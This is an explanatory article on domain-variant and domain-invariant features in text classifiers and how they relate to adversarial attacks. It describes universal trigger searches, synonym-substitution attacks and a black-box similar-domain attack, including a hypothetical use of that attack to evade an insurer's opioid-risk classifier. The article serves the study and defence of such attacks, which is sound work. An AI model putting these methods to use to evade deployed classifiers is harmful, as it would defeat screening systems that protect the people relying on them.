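# Domain-variant and domain-invariant features in text classifiers and their role in adversarial vulnerability

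## What are domain-variant and domain-invariant features?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters and systems that flag abusive comments are examples. Much of the research on how classifiers handle unfamiliar text uses a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of product reviews as positive (the reviewer liked the product) or negative (the reviewer didn't). The program learns the rules for this from training data, a collection of reviews that already carry the correct answer, or label.

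A feature is any property of the text that the classifier can use. In the simplest systems, each feature records whether a certain word occurs in a review, and the classifier learns a weight for each word. The weight is positive for "excellent", negative for "broken", and close to zero for "the". To classify a new review, the classifier adds up the weights of the words it finds. Neural networks compute their own features in their inner layers, and these seldom correspond to single words. But single words are much easier to reason about, and most of the definitions come from people who worked with them.

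A domain is a kind of text with its own vocabulary, style and topics. Book reviews are one domain and kitchenware reviews are another. Classifiers often have to be trained on one domain and used on another, because labeling text costs money and someone with labeled book reviews may want to classify blender reviews. Only some of what a classifier learns from book reviews applies to blender reviews. "Excellent" is praise in both, but "well-written" hardly ever appears in blender reviews, so it doesn't help classify them.

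Domain-variant features have long been a problem for accuracy, and they may also be a problem for security. Siddhartha Datta's *Learn2Weight* (2022) describes an attacker who makes misleading edits to texts from one domain and uses them to fool a classifier built for a similar domain. Is a classifier that relies on words like "well-written" easier to fool than one that relies on "excellent"? Answering this requires distinguishing whether a word carries information about the label from whether its behaviour is stable across domains.

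### The two distinctions

| | Domain-invariant | Domain-variant |
|---|---|---|
| **Class-dependent** | "excellent", "terrible" | "well-written" (books), "reliable" (electronics) |
| **Class-independent** | "the" | "chapter" |

The word "the" appears in every kind of review and doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion. "Chapter" indicates that the review is about a book, but it appears in both positive and negative reviews.

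Let d be a domain, y a label, and f the event that a text contains the feature. Then P(f | d) is the share of texts in the domain that contain the feature, and P(y | f, d) is the share of those texts that have label y.

- A feature is class-dependent in domain d if P(y | f, d) differs from P(y | d), so that seeing the feature changes the odds of the label. If the two are equal, it is class-independent.
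- A feature is domain-invariant over a set of domains if P(y | f, d) is the same for every d in the set.
- A feature is domain-variant over that set if either P(f | d) or P(y | f, d) changes from one domain to another.

The last two definitions overlap. "Chapter" is unrelated to the label in every domain, but it is much rarer outside book reviews. Such words count as domain-variant, because a classifier can learn accidental associations with them in one domain and has no chance to unlearn them in another. In real data, no word behaves exactly the same way in every domain. "Excellent" is surely a little more common in some product categories than in others, so in practice the distinction is a matter of degree.

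A word's frequency and its relation to the label can both change between domains. Suppose "reliable" occurs in 80 of 2,000 electronics reviews, and 68 of those 80 are positive. If half of the 2,000 reviews are positive, P(f | d) is 0.04 and P(positive | f, d) is 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected without seeing the word. Now suppose it occurs in only 10 of 2,000 book reviews, also evenly split, and that five of the 10 are positive ("a reliable guide") and five negative ("the plot twists are reliable to the point of tedium"). P(f | d) falls to 0.005 and P(positive | f, d) to 0.5, so the word no longer helps predict the label.

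When a word becomes rare in a new domain, the classifier loses evidence it had learned to use. If the word's relation to the label changes instead, the classifier still uses the word as evidence but misinterprets it. For example, "predictable" is a complaint about a thriller but close to a compliment about a battery. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) considers the reverse of the first problem, in which the new domain's most useful features never occur in the training domain. For such a feature, P(y | f, d) is undefined in the training domain, and no amount of labelled text from that domain can supply a weight for it.

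All of these properties depend on the set of domains being considered. "Excellent" may be invariant across reviews of books, DVDs and toasters, but not once sarcastic social media posts are included. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) states the corresponding principle for learning, that a model should learn only relationships that hold across all of its training environments, which might be encyclopedic text, news, social media or film subtitles. By definition, adding a domain to the set can only remove invariant features, never add them. With a single domain, every feature is trivially invariant, so a classifier trained only on book reviews cannot learn from its data that "well-written" is domain-specific.

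### Pivot features and structural correspondence learning

The distinction comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to make a classifier trained on one domain work in another. *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) called the stable features "pivots". Pivots occur often in both domains and behave the same way in both, and the paper aimed to use them to work out what the other features mean.

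Work on pivot features began with a task other than text classification, labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, adjective and so on. A program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had to label abstracts from the biomedical database MEDLINE, and it mistook "signal" for an adjective in the phrase "with normal signal transduction". Elsewhere in the biomedical text, "signal" comes directly before "required", "from" and "for". In the newspaper, the nouns "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" come before those same words. "Required", "from" and "for" therefore serve as pivots, connecting the unfamiliar word "signal" to familiar nouns without any labelled biomedical sentences.

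For reviews the method, structural correspondence learning, goes as follows. Suppose there are labelled book reviews and a pile of kitchenware reviews without labels.

1. Choose the pivots. For sentiment they should be frequent in both domains and also matter to the task; Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, give "great" and "excellent" as likely choices.
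2. For each pivot, train a small linear classifier to predict from the other words of a review whether the pivot occurs in it. This needs no human labels, because the review itself contains the answer. The pivot must be hidden from its own classifier, or the task would be trivial.
3. Put the weights of these classifiers side by side in a matrix W, with one column per pivot and one row per word. Words that keep company with the same pivots have similar rows. "Well-written" in book reviews and "sturdy" in kitchenware reviews should both predict "excellent" and count against "terrible".
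4. Compress the matrix by singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ, a standard technique that finds the few directions along which the rows differ most. The top h columns of U, turned into rows, form a projection θ. Multiplying a review's word vector x by θ gives a short list of h numbers, and reviews from different domains can get similar lists without sharing much vocabulary. Blitzer and his co-authors set h to 25 and found that anything between 20 and 100 made little difference.
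5. Train the sentiment classifier on the labelled book reviews, giving it both the original words x and the new numbers θx. Then run it on the kitchenware.

With about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences, Blitzer and colleagues raised accuracy on the biomedical sentences from 87.9 to 88.9 per cent, a fairly small gain. Accuracy rose more on words that had not appeared in training, from 68.4 to 72.0 per cent, as one would expect from a method for interpreting unfamiliar words.

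The method was more useful for sentiment classification. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) extended it to product reviews and measured the error due to adaptation, which is the extra error a classifier makes because it was trained on another domain. The extended method reduced this error by an average of 46 per cent compared with a classifier without adaptation, and by 30 per cent compared with the 2006 version.

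Structural correspondence learning tries to translate domain-variant features rather than discard them. In *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018) argue that pivot methods still lose information because they have to play down features that separate the classes in only one domain. This criticism seems only partly fair to the original algorithm, which keeps the unchanged word vector in the classifier's input. The underlying concern is sound, however, because a representation that kept only words like "the" would make all domains look alike but be worthless. In *Candidate talk*, a lecture abstract, Blitzer accordingly describes a good representation as one that makes the domains appear similar while preserving its power to tell the classes apart.

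### The Amazon review dataset

The 2007 work also produced a dataset of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which researchers continued to use for years. The reviews have ratings from one to five stars, and each domain has 1,000 reviews labelled positive and 1,000 labelled negative. The dataset also includes many more unlabelled reviews, but reported counts differ. Barnes and colleagues report 4,000 to 7,000 crawled reviews per domain, whereas Ziser and Reichart list 6,000 unlabelled reviews for books and 34,741 for DVDs.

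Each domain has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing gets 50 per cent accuracy in every domain. A word is class-dependent exactly when the reviews that contain it are not split evenly between the classes. The even split also means that a higher share of negative reviews can't explain a drop in accuracy in a new domain.

Barnes and colleagues used the dataset to measure how well a plain linear classifier works on a new domain without adaptation. Its features were the words of the review, and the figures are the percentages of reviews it classified correctly.

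| Training domain | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Books** | – | 76.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| **DVDs** | 73.6 | – | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| **Electronics** | 67.9 | 69.2 | – | 82.4 |
| **Kitchen** | 67.7 | 70.2 | 81.6 | – |

A classifier trained on electronics reviews works quite well on kitchen appliance reviews, and vice versa, presumably because reviewers of both use similar words to say whether a product works. A classifier trained on either does much worse on book reviews. Ziser and Reichart's neural version of structural correspondence learning raised average accuracy across all twelve domain pairs by about five points, but by little more than two between electronics and kitchen appliances, where there was less room for improvement. These models are old, but the figures illustrate how much a word's usefulness can depend on the domain.

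### The same ideas under other names

Related fields draw these distinctions slightly differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes semantic features, which are relevant to the task in the true distribution of texts, from background features, such as writing style or syntax, which aren't. It counts a feature as relevant if P(feature | y) differs from P(feature), which by Bayes' rule is equivalent to class-dependence. The survey also defines biased features, which are irrelevant in the true distribution but predictive in the training data.

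In the two-by-two table, "excellent" is semantic and "the" and "chapter" are background, but the class-dependent, domain-variant cell contains both semantic and biased features. "Well-written" is semantic because it expresses approval. The name of a publisher whose books happened to get good reviews in the year the data was collected is biased. A defence that removes all domain-variant features therefore discards real evidence of sentiment along with chance correlations.

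Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that, in general, one can't tell domain-variant features from domain-invariant ones by looking at the data. His example is the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a collection where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews. The two words are equally informative, in the sense that each shifts the odds of the label. Yet changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In Eisenstein's terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing", which means that changing "pizza" while holding the rest of the text fixed never changes the label.

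Eisenstein uses a toy grammar in which reviewers discuss pizza or sushi to show how a word's correlation with sentiment can change between domains. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. The grammar produces positive pizza reviews with probability (1+α)/4 and negative ones with probability (1−α)/4, and these probabilities are reversed for sushi. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore (1+α)/2. If α is 0.6, 80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive. In a town that prefers sushi, where α is −0.6, only 20 per cent are, although the word "pizza" means the same thing. Eisenstein argues more broadly that frequencies of this kind shift easily between domains while word meanings tend to remain stable, which is a reason to expect non-causal features to usually be domain-variant.

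Negation can make even words like "great" less informative. In the grammar, a positive review can say "is great" or "isn't disappointing", and a negative one "is disappointing" or "isn't great". If both classes negate their adjectives exactly half the time, "great" is equally common in each and doesn't help predict the label, although swapping it for "disappointing" still flips every label. More realistically, if 10 per cent of the sentences in each class use a negation, 90 per cent of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive. In a domain where 25 per cent do, the figure falls to 75 per cent. The relation between a pivot and the label therefore depends on how often a domain uses negation, so even the best entries in the invariant column are only approximately invariant.

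Counterfactual invariance and domain-invariance sound alike but often differ for the same word. "Excellent" is domain-invariant, but the label is not counterfactually invariant to it. The reverse is true of "chapter", which is domain-variant even though the label is counterfactually invariant to it.

Negation also complicates the definition of spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not because of what the label means. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), by Feder, Keith and colleagues, mentions a well-known example from inference, the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words are associated with contradiction in data written by crowdworkers, but not in text from more natural conditions. Making a model ignore "not" wouldn't solve the problem, because deleting a "not" often does change the right answer.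 *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that spurious features like this, on which the label partly depends, are the more common kind in language tasks. Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the task. The definitions of domain-variance require only counts from several domains, not knowledge of the task, but they can't explain why a feature varies.

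### Adversarial examples for text

An adversarial example is a text edited so that a classifier mislabels it, while its correct label stays the same. The most common edits are small. Character edits swap, delete, insert or replace letters, so that "reliable" becomes "relaible". People can still read the word, but a classifier may have no entry for the misspelling and lose the evidence the word provided. Word substitutions replace a word with a near-synonym, such as "reliable" with "dependable". The attacker hopes that the classifier has learned a strong weight for the first word and a weak one for the second. Li and colleagues also list paraphrases of whole sentences, which are rarer because good ones are hard to generate, and universal perturbations, which are fixed strings of words that mislead the classifier when added to almost any text of a given class.

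An adversarial edit must leave the true label unchanged. If an attacker turns "an excellent kettle" into "an adequate kettle" and the classifier switches to negative, the classifier may be right. Character edits usually preserve the label. For word substitutions, attackers need extra constraints, such as a list of approved synonyms, and with universal perturbations they assume that a nonsense phrase adds no meaning. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the true label and checks that the prediction changes with it. An adversarial attack is a search for failures of invariance, but if the edit changes the true label, the attack becomes a sensitivity test scored against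 the wrong label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the decision and therefore which word to edit first. Li and colleagues call an attack grey-box if the attacker sees only the model's numerical scores for each class, and black-box if the attacker sees only the final decision. With scores, the attacker can delete words one at a time and see which deletion changes the score most; the final decision alone gives less information. *Learn2Weight* uses "black-box" for an attacker with even less information, who prepares the edits in a similar domain without needing to observe the victim's output labels.

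The basic measurement compares clean accuracy, the share of texts the classifier gets right before editing, with accuracy under attack, the share it gets right afterwards. Researchers also report the number of queries the attacker needed and the attack success rate, usually counted over the texts the classifier originally got right. Say a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right and an attack finds a working edit for 540 of those. Clean accuracy is 90 per cent, accuracy under attack is 36 per cent and the success rate is 60 per cent. The attack results depend on the attacker as well as the classifier. An attacker that searches longer or accepts looser synonyms will lower the same model's accuracy further.

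When the edited texts come from a different domain than the training data, the drop in accuracy has two parts, one from the change of domain and one from the edits. The linear classifier trained on book reviews classified 74.0 per cent of unedited kitchenware reviews correctly. If its accuracy fell to 60 per cent on edited kitchenware reviews, the edits would account for 14 points of the drop, and the change of domain would account for the difference between 74 per cent and its accuracy on book reviews.

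## Why might domain-variant features make a classifier easier to fool?

Relying on domain-variant features may make a classifier vulnerable to small edits for three main reasons. First, an attacker can often change such a feature without changing the correct label. Second, the classifier may have seen the feature too rarely to learn a sensible weight for it. Third, classifiers trained on similar data may learn the same unreliable features, so that an edit designed to fool one also fools the others. Each reason applies to only some domain-variant features and can apply to domain-invariant features too.

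### Edits that leave the label unchanged

Consider an invented book-review classifier that adds up word weights and answers "positive" if the total is above zero.

| Word | good | decent | slow | novel | book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Perhaps the training reviews containing "novel" happened to be more positive than those containing "book". The review "Good novel, slow" scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = +0.9. If an attacker replaces "novel" with "book", the score falls to −0.2 and the prediction changes from positive to negative, although the reviewer's opinion is the same.

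*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) points out that the word "Spielberg" predicts positive film reviews without expressing approval. In the causal account given in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), a background factor influences both the wording of a text and its label, so the two become correlated. This correlation helps the classifier as long as new texts resemble the training data, but an attacker can exploit it by changing the wording. For example, if a classifier has learned to associate film jargon with negative reviews, adding jargon to a positive review is likely to make the classifier label it incorrectly.

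This argument doesn't apply to domain-variant words that express an opinion, such as "well-written". An attacker can also exploit invariant words, for example by replacing "excellent" with a synonym that has a lower weight.

### Universal triggers

The strongest evidence for this mechanism comes from universal triggers, which are fixed strings of the kind introduced earlier as universal perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) describes a search for them that starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. The search uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would move the model furthest towards the wrong answer, tries the best candidates, and repeats.

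For sentiment, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words from the search, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would not be a fair test. The results therefore show that irrelevant words can fool the classifier, but not that an unrestricted attack would choose them.

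A second experiment compared triggers with known flaws in a dataset. It used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which crowdworkers wrote the second sentence so that it followed from the first (entailment), contradicted it, or did neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5 to 0.03 per cent. To see whether the triggers matched accidents of the dataset, Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

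PMI(w, y) = log [ P(w, y) / (P(w) P(y)) ]

PMI is zero if word w and label y occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. The trigger words ranked high in PMI for the labels they produced, with "nobody" first. Wallace and colleagues also tested the reverse. Without any gradient search, they put words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailment pairs. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut a classifier's accuracy from about 89 per cent to below 4 per cent.

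This is close to direct evidence about domain-variant features, because negation words don't signal contradiction in more natural text. But "nobody" and "no" can change what a sentence means, so the edit may change the correct label. That objection is weaker for "tv" and for "championship", a trigger that reduced three classifiers' accuracy on entailment pairs to less than 1 per cent.

Triggers lowered average accuracy much less on contradiction pairs, by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap. So a classifier can rely on a spurious feature that a particular attack can't exploit. Word associations also didn't fully explain the triggers that worked on a reading comprehension task. When Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers per question type from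 strongly associated words, the best did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's desired answer alone.

### Attacks through unintended features

An attacker can also exploit properties of a text other than its words. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked classifiers built by transfer learning, in which a developer trains a smaller classifier (the student) on top of a large public model (the teacher). The attacker can inspect the teacher but can only query the student. Pal and Tople looked for unintended features, which the student uses even though they don't capture the task.

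Article length was one domain-variant feature in a fake-news detector built on the language model BERT, which could read at most 512 units of text. In the training data, 72 per cent of the real articles reached that limit, compared with 45 per cent of the fake ones, so a short article was more likely to be fake. When Pal and Tople removed sentences from 100 real articles, the detector's accuracy on them fell from about 90 per cent to 12 per cent. Its accuracy on fake articles rose to 100 per cent as they got shorter.

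Shortening a real article doesn't make it fake, so this looks like a clear failure. But length may not account for the whole drop, because removing sentences also removes words, names and other signs of real news, and the experiment didn't test removing the same content while keeping the length fixed. Length is probably domain-variant as well, since another news collection might contain many short, genuine reports, but Pal and Tople used only one collection.

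In another attack, copying sentences from a real article into 100 fake articles, one sentence at a time, reduced the detector's accuracy from 100 to 61 per cent. Yet the same detector resisted an attack that replaced individual words, which had worked well on student models built on GloVe, a public list of word vectors. The features a classifier relies on affect which attacks will work, and a classifier that withstands word swaps may still be easy to fool with other attacks.

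The word-replacement attack is weaker evidence about unintended features. It changed at most 20 per cent of the words and flipped the classifier's label for about 95 per cent of film reviews, but many of the words it replaced express sentiment, such as "terrible", which became "unspeakable". It also turned "the laughs are few and far between" into "several and far between", which arguably changes the meaning. Pal and Tople conclude that transfer learning makes classifiers more vulnerable, but they base this on a comparison with attacks that other researchers had run on other models, one of which succeeded slightly more often than theirs (97 against 96.7 per cent). A better comparison would be to train the same classifier with and without the teacher.

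### Rare words and chance associations

The second mechanism is chance correlation, which can occur even in a dataset with no systematic flaw. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* that some words will always look informative by luck. Suppose "definitely" and "certainly" are both unrelated to sentiment. In a finite set of reviews, "definitely" may happen to appear more often in the positive ones, and the classifier will learn a positive weight for it. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" in a negative review to push the classifier towards labelling it positive.

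The effect depends on how rare the words are. Take a word that is equally likely in both classes and makes up a share p of all the text, in a training set of D words. A simple classifier called naive Bayes gives it a weight equal to the log of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes. The correct weight is zero. The observed weight varies around zero roughly as a normal distribution, with variance of at least

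σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1).

With V such words, the expected number whose weight exceeds a threshold γ is at least V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the training set has 200,000 words and 10,000 uninformative words occur about ten times each, so that p is 1/20,000. Then σ is about 0.32. Set γ to 0.69, which corresponds to a word that is twice as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. The formula gives at least 140 words that pass this threshold by luck, and as many again that lean the other way. If each word instead occurred 1,000 times, σ would be about 0.03 and practically none would pass. (The normal approximation is rough for words with only ten occurrences, but the contrast is large enough that this hardly matters.)

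The same reasoning limits how many words an attacker has to add. With 10,000 of these rare words, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one has an accidental weight of 1.08 or more, meaning it looks about three times as common in one class as in the other. If the real evidence in a review adds up to 5, inserting that word five times is enough to outweigh it.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested an attack that replaced about 10 per cent of the words in a text with close synonyms. On spam, the attack reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 97.1 to 15.1 per cent. On Yelp reviews, it reduced a recurrent neural network's accuracy from 94.7 to 33.2 per cent. Random changes left the network's accuracy at 94.5 per cent, so the choice of words clearly mattered. But the experiments didn't isolate the words with chance associations, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm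 it.

Li, Liu and colleagues provide more specific evidence in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, which predates their survey. They generated triggers for several classifiers and counted how often each trigger word appeared in the training data. In the film reviews, "appears" occurred 11 times and "feels" 12 times, always in the class the attacker was aiming for. "Lawrence" occurred 12 times, 11 of them in that class. As the theory predicts, these words are rare, occur almost entirely in one class, and have no obvious connection to sentiment.

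A word that appears mostly in one class doesn't always make an effective trigger. When Li and colleagues used the five words with the highest PMI as triggers, they fooled a recurrent network only 10 to 20 per cent of the time and a convolutional network 10 to 50 per cent. This is probably because PMI favours very rare words. A word that occurs once is perfectly associated with one class, but a single occurrence barely changes the classifier's weights. The best trigger words may be rare enough to appear mostly in one class by chance, but common enough for the classifier to learn from.

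The same five words never fooled a network based on self-attention, in which the representation of each word depends on the words around it. The search still found triggers for this network, but they weren't words associated with the target class. For example, only one of the 30 occurrences of "mess" was in that class. When the network used ready-made word vectors from GloVe or FastText, triggers fooled it on every film review tested. Some of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from the word vectors rather than from accidents in the labelled data.

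Rarity is different from domain-variance. A word can be rare in every domain and have the same relation to the label in all of them, which makes it domain-invariant even if a classifier learns a badly wrong weight for it. "Chapter" is domain-variant but common in book reviews, so a classifier has plenty of data to learn that it is uninformative there. Words like "sturdy", which is rare in book reviews and common in kitchenware reviews, have both properties. They are a particular problem when a classifier is moved to a domain where they are common, because a weight learned from a handful of examples then affects many decisions.

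### Why one attack might fool several classifiers

If two classifiers learn the same accidental associations, an edit that exploits those associations should fool both. This is one possible cause of adversarial transfer. Transfer matters because an attacker could prepare edits against their own model without access to the victim's.

Wallace and colleagues chose the SNLI triggers using two classifiers, then tested whether they transferred to a third. The third classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90 points on average, slightly more than the other two classifiers' accuracy did.

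Transfer was much weaker for the synonym attack on Yelp reviews. Kuleshov and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier with clean accuracies between 88 and 95 per cent. Examples made against one classifier reduced its accuracy to between 33 and 50 per cent, but accuracy stayed between 78 and 91 per cent when the examples were tested on a different classifier. This may be because every classifier trained on SNLI learns the strong associations in that dataset, while a search that tailors its edits to one review and one model also finds quirks of that model.

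Attacks do not always transfer between classifiers trained on the same data. Li and colleagues trained all their Yelp classifiers on the same reviews and made triggers against a recurrent network that used GloVe vectors. These triggers were 73 per cent as successful as a direct attack against a self-attention network that also used GloVe, but had no success against one that used FastText. Yuan and co-authors, who tailored their edits to each text, came to the opposite conclusion, that a network's architecture matters more for transfer than its word vectors. Both findings imply that similar data is only one reason classifiers share weaknesses.

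Domain-invariant features can also let attacks transfer between domains. Classifiers for book reviews and blender reviews will both learn a high weight for "excellent", so replacing it with a rare synonym might fool both. Whether attacks built in one domain actually succeed in another, as in the similar-domain attack Datta describes, is a separate question.

### Removing a feature can create a new weakness

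An obvious defence is to stop the classifier from using domain-variant words. In the invented example, this means setting the weights of "novel" and "book" to zero.

| Review | Original score | Score with "novel" and "book" at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Good novel, slow | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Good book, slow | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Decent novel, slow | +0.3 | −0.5 |

With the domain-variant feature removed, replacing "novel" with "book" has no effect. But replacing "good" with "decent" now changes the score from +0.1 to −0.5, which flips the answer. The original classifier would have scored the edited text +0.3, so its answer would not have changed.

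An edit succeeds if it changes the score by more than the margin, the distance between the score and zero. In the original classifier, the margin was 0.9 and the most damaging edit changed the score by 1.1. Removing the two words reduced the effect of the most damaging edit to 0.6, but it also reduced the margin to 0.1. The word "novel" was an unreliable sign of a positive review, but it supported the right answer in this case.

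Removing "novel" improves the scores of other reviews. "Slow novel" originally scores −0.1, so the classifier correctly but narrowly calls it negative. Without "novel" it scores −0.9. Whether removal helps overall depends on how often the word supports the right answer. In the training domain it usually does, which is how it got its weight. In a new domain where "novel" has no connection to sentiment, the word is as likely to hurt as to help, so removing it does less harm.

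In practice a developer would retrain the classifier instead of just deleting weights, which would change the remaining weights. That could increase the margins again, but it could also make the classifier depend more on the difference between "good" and "decent". A fair test of such a defence therefore has to run a new attack that can change any word on the retrained classifier, because repeating the old edits would only show that those edits no longer work.

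### Do attacks actually change domain-variant words?

This doesn't settle whether attackers tend to change domain-variant words in practice. Li and colleagues say in their survey that white-box attacks tend to alter biased features, because gradients help identify them. That is a reasonable expectation, but biased features are only some of the domain-variant ones.

No known test from 2025 or 2026 sorts attacked words by how they behave across domains. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in July 2025) comes closest. It presents a method that checks whether the words behind a prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. In one example, a BERT-based classifier correctly classified an Amazon review as negative, mainly because of words such as "back", "anything" and "through".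 Inserting those three words into a positive review made the classifier label it negative.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues also designed an attack based on this idea. If a word is related to the predicted class, the attack replaces it with a similar word that the classifier weights less. If a word is unrelated, the attack replaces it with one that the classifier associates with another class. They report that it was more effective than A2T, an established attack, and needed fewer edits. But because the attack combines both kinds of replacement, its success doesn't show that the unrelated words made the classifier easier to fool. In one example, it fools the classifier by changing "entertaining" to "humorous", and both words are clearly related to a positive review.

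The paper also contains a counterexample, the negative review that the classifier had judged by irrelevant words. Its classification survived both an automated attack and a manual one that replaced those words with synonyms, although deleting some of the same words changed it. A prediction can therefore be based on poor evidence and still withstand a particular kind of edit. Such predictions may also be fairly uncommon. In one set of 245 correct predictions from classifiers for six datasets, 19 counted as untrustworthy.

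Other recent studies measure how often attacks succeed but do not identify which features cause the failures. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), three attacks reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.8 per cent to 44.3, 27.6 and 5.8 per cent. The most damaging attack changed 21 per cent of the words, while the other two changed about 13 per cent. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports that a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, mostly kept its correct answers after mild word substitutions and the addition of a short harmless phrase. The experiment tested only a few weak edits, so it provides little evidence of how the filter would handle a determined attacker. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) aims to produce triggers that read naturally, because simple checks can detect strings like "zoning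 tapping fiennes".

To test whether attacks target domain-variant words, researchers could measure each word's relation to the label in several review domains, train a classifier on one of them, and attack it without restricting which words the attack may change. They would then compare the changed words with unchanged words of similar frequency and influence on the classifier. Without that comparison, domain-variant words could appear to be targets only because they are rare or the classifier gives them large weights.

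## Can an attack built in one domain fool a classifier from another, and why?

An attack built against one classifier can fool another trained on different data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that this often happens as long as both models perform the same task. Datta's similar-domain attack, from *Learn2Weight*, relies on this. In one experiment, a book-review classifier correctly labelled only 39.5 per cent of magazine reviews that had been edited to fool a magazine-review classifier. Datta attributes this to domain-variant features. The experiment is decent evidence that the attack works, but much weaker evidence for that explanation.

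### How the similar-domain attack works

The attacker only needs to know what task the attacked classifier performs. The attack has four steps.

1. Collect labelled texts from a related domain, the attack domain, and train a substitute classifier on them.
2. Run the substitute on other texts from the attack domain and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
3. Edit those texts until the substitute changes its answer.
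4. Submit the edited texts to the attacked classifier.

For step 3, Datta uses the fast gradient sign method, a technique that began with images. It moves an input x a small distance in the direction that increases the model's error fastest:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the substitute's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and ε sets the size of the step. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so the text version moves the word's vector and then picks the dictionary word closest to the new position. It does this at randomly chosen positions in the text until the substitute's answer changes. Datta set ε to 0.4 and also used that value to limit replacements to 40 per cent of the words in a text. The new word doesn't have to be a synonym.

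Datta gives the example of an insurer that uses a classifier to predict which patients are likely to abuse opioids. A doctor could train a substitute classifier on other patient histories and use it to find a small change, such as "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", that changes the insurer's prediction from "high risk" to "low risk". This attack needs no trial queries, while most black-box attacks need many, which an insurer might notice or block. Datta did not test this example, and the experiments used product reviews.

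*Explain2Attack* (2020) had already described an attack that trains a substitute model on a different dataset. The attack used the substitute to choose which words to edit, but still depended partly on the attacked model. The paper's conclusion left open why and when such attacks transfer.

### The Amazon experiment

Datta used a version of the Amazon dataset with 25 product categories and reserved one fifth of the labelled reviews in each category, about 400, for testing. In the main experiment, both the substitute classifier and the attacked classifier were LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network.

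The two accuracy columns in the table below are from Datta. The last two columns, calculated by subtraction, split the drop in accuracy into the part due to the change of domain and the part due to the edits.

| Classifier | Reviews | Unedited | Edited | Loss from domain | Loss from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Books** | Books | 0.880 | 0.525 | – | 0.355 |
| | Magazines | 0.745 | 0.395 | 0.135 | 0.350 |
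| | Baby products | 0.726 | 0.398 | 0.154 | 0.328 |
| | DVDs | 0.646 | 0.421 | 0.234 | 0.225 |
| **Magazines** | Magazines | 0.960 | 0.570 | – | 0.390 |
| | Baby products | 0.673 | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.330 |
| | DVDs | 0.663 | 0.366 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| | Books | 0.739 | 0.381 | 0.221 | 0.358 |
| **Baby products** | Baby products | 0.890 | 0.632 | – | 0.258 |
| | DVDs | 0.652 | 0.386 | 0.238 | 0.266 |
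| | Books | 0.624 | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| | Magazines | 0.665 | 0.401 | 0.225 | 0.264 |

The book classifier's accuracy falls by 0.485, from 0.880 on ordinary book reviews to 0.395 on edited magazine reviews. The change of domain would cause 0.135 of this drop even without an attack. Editing causes the other 0.350, almost the same as the 0.355 drop it causes on book reviews.

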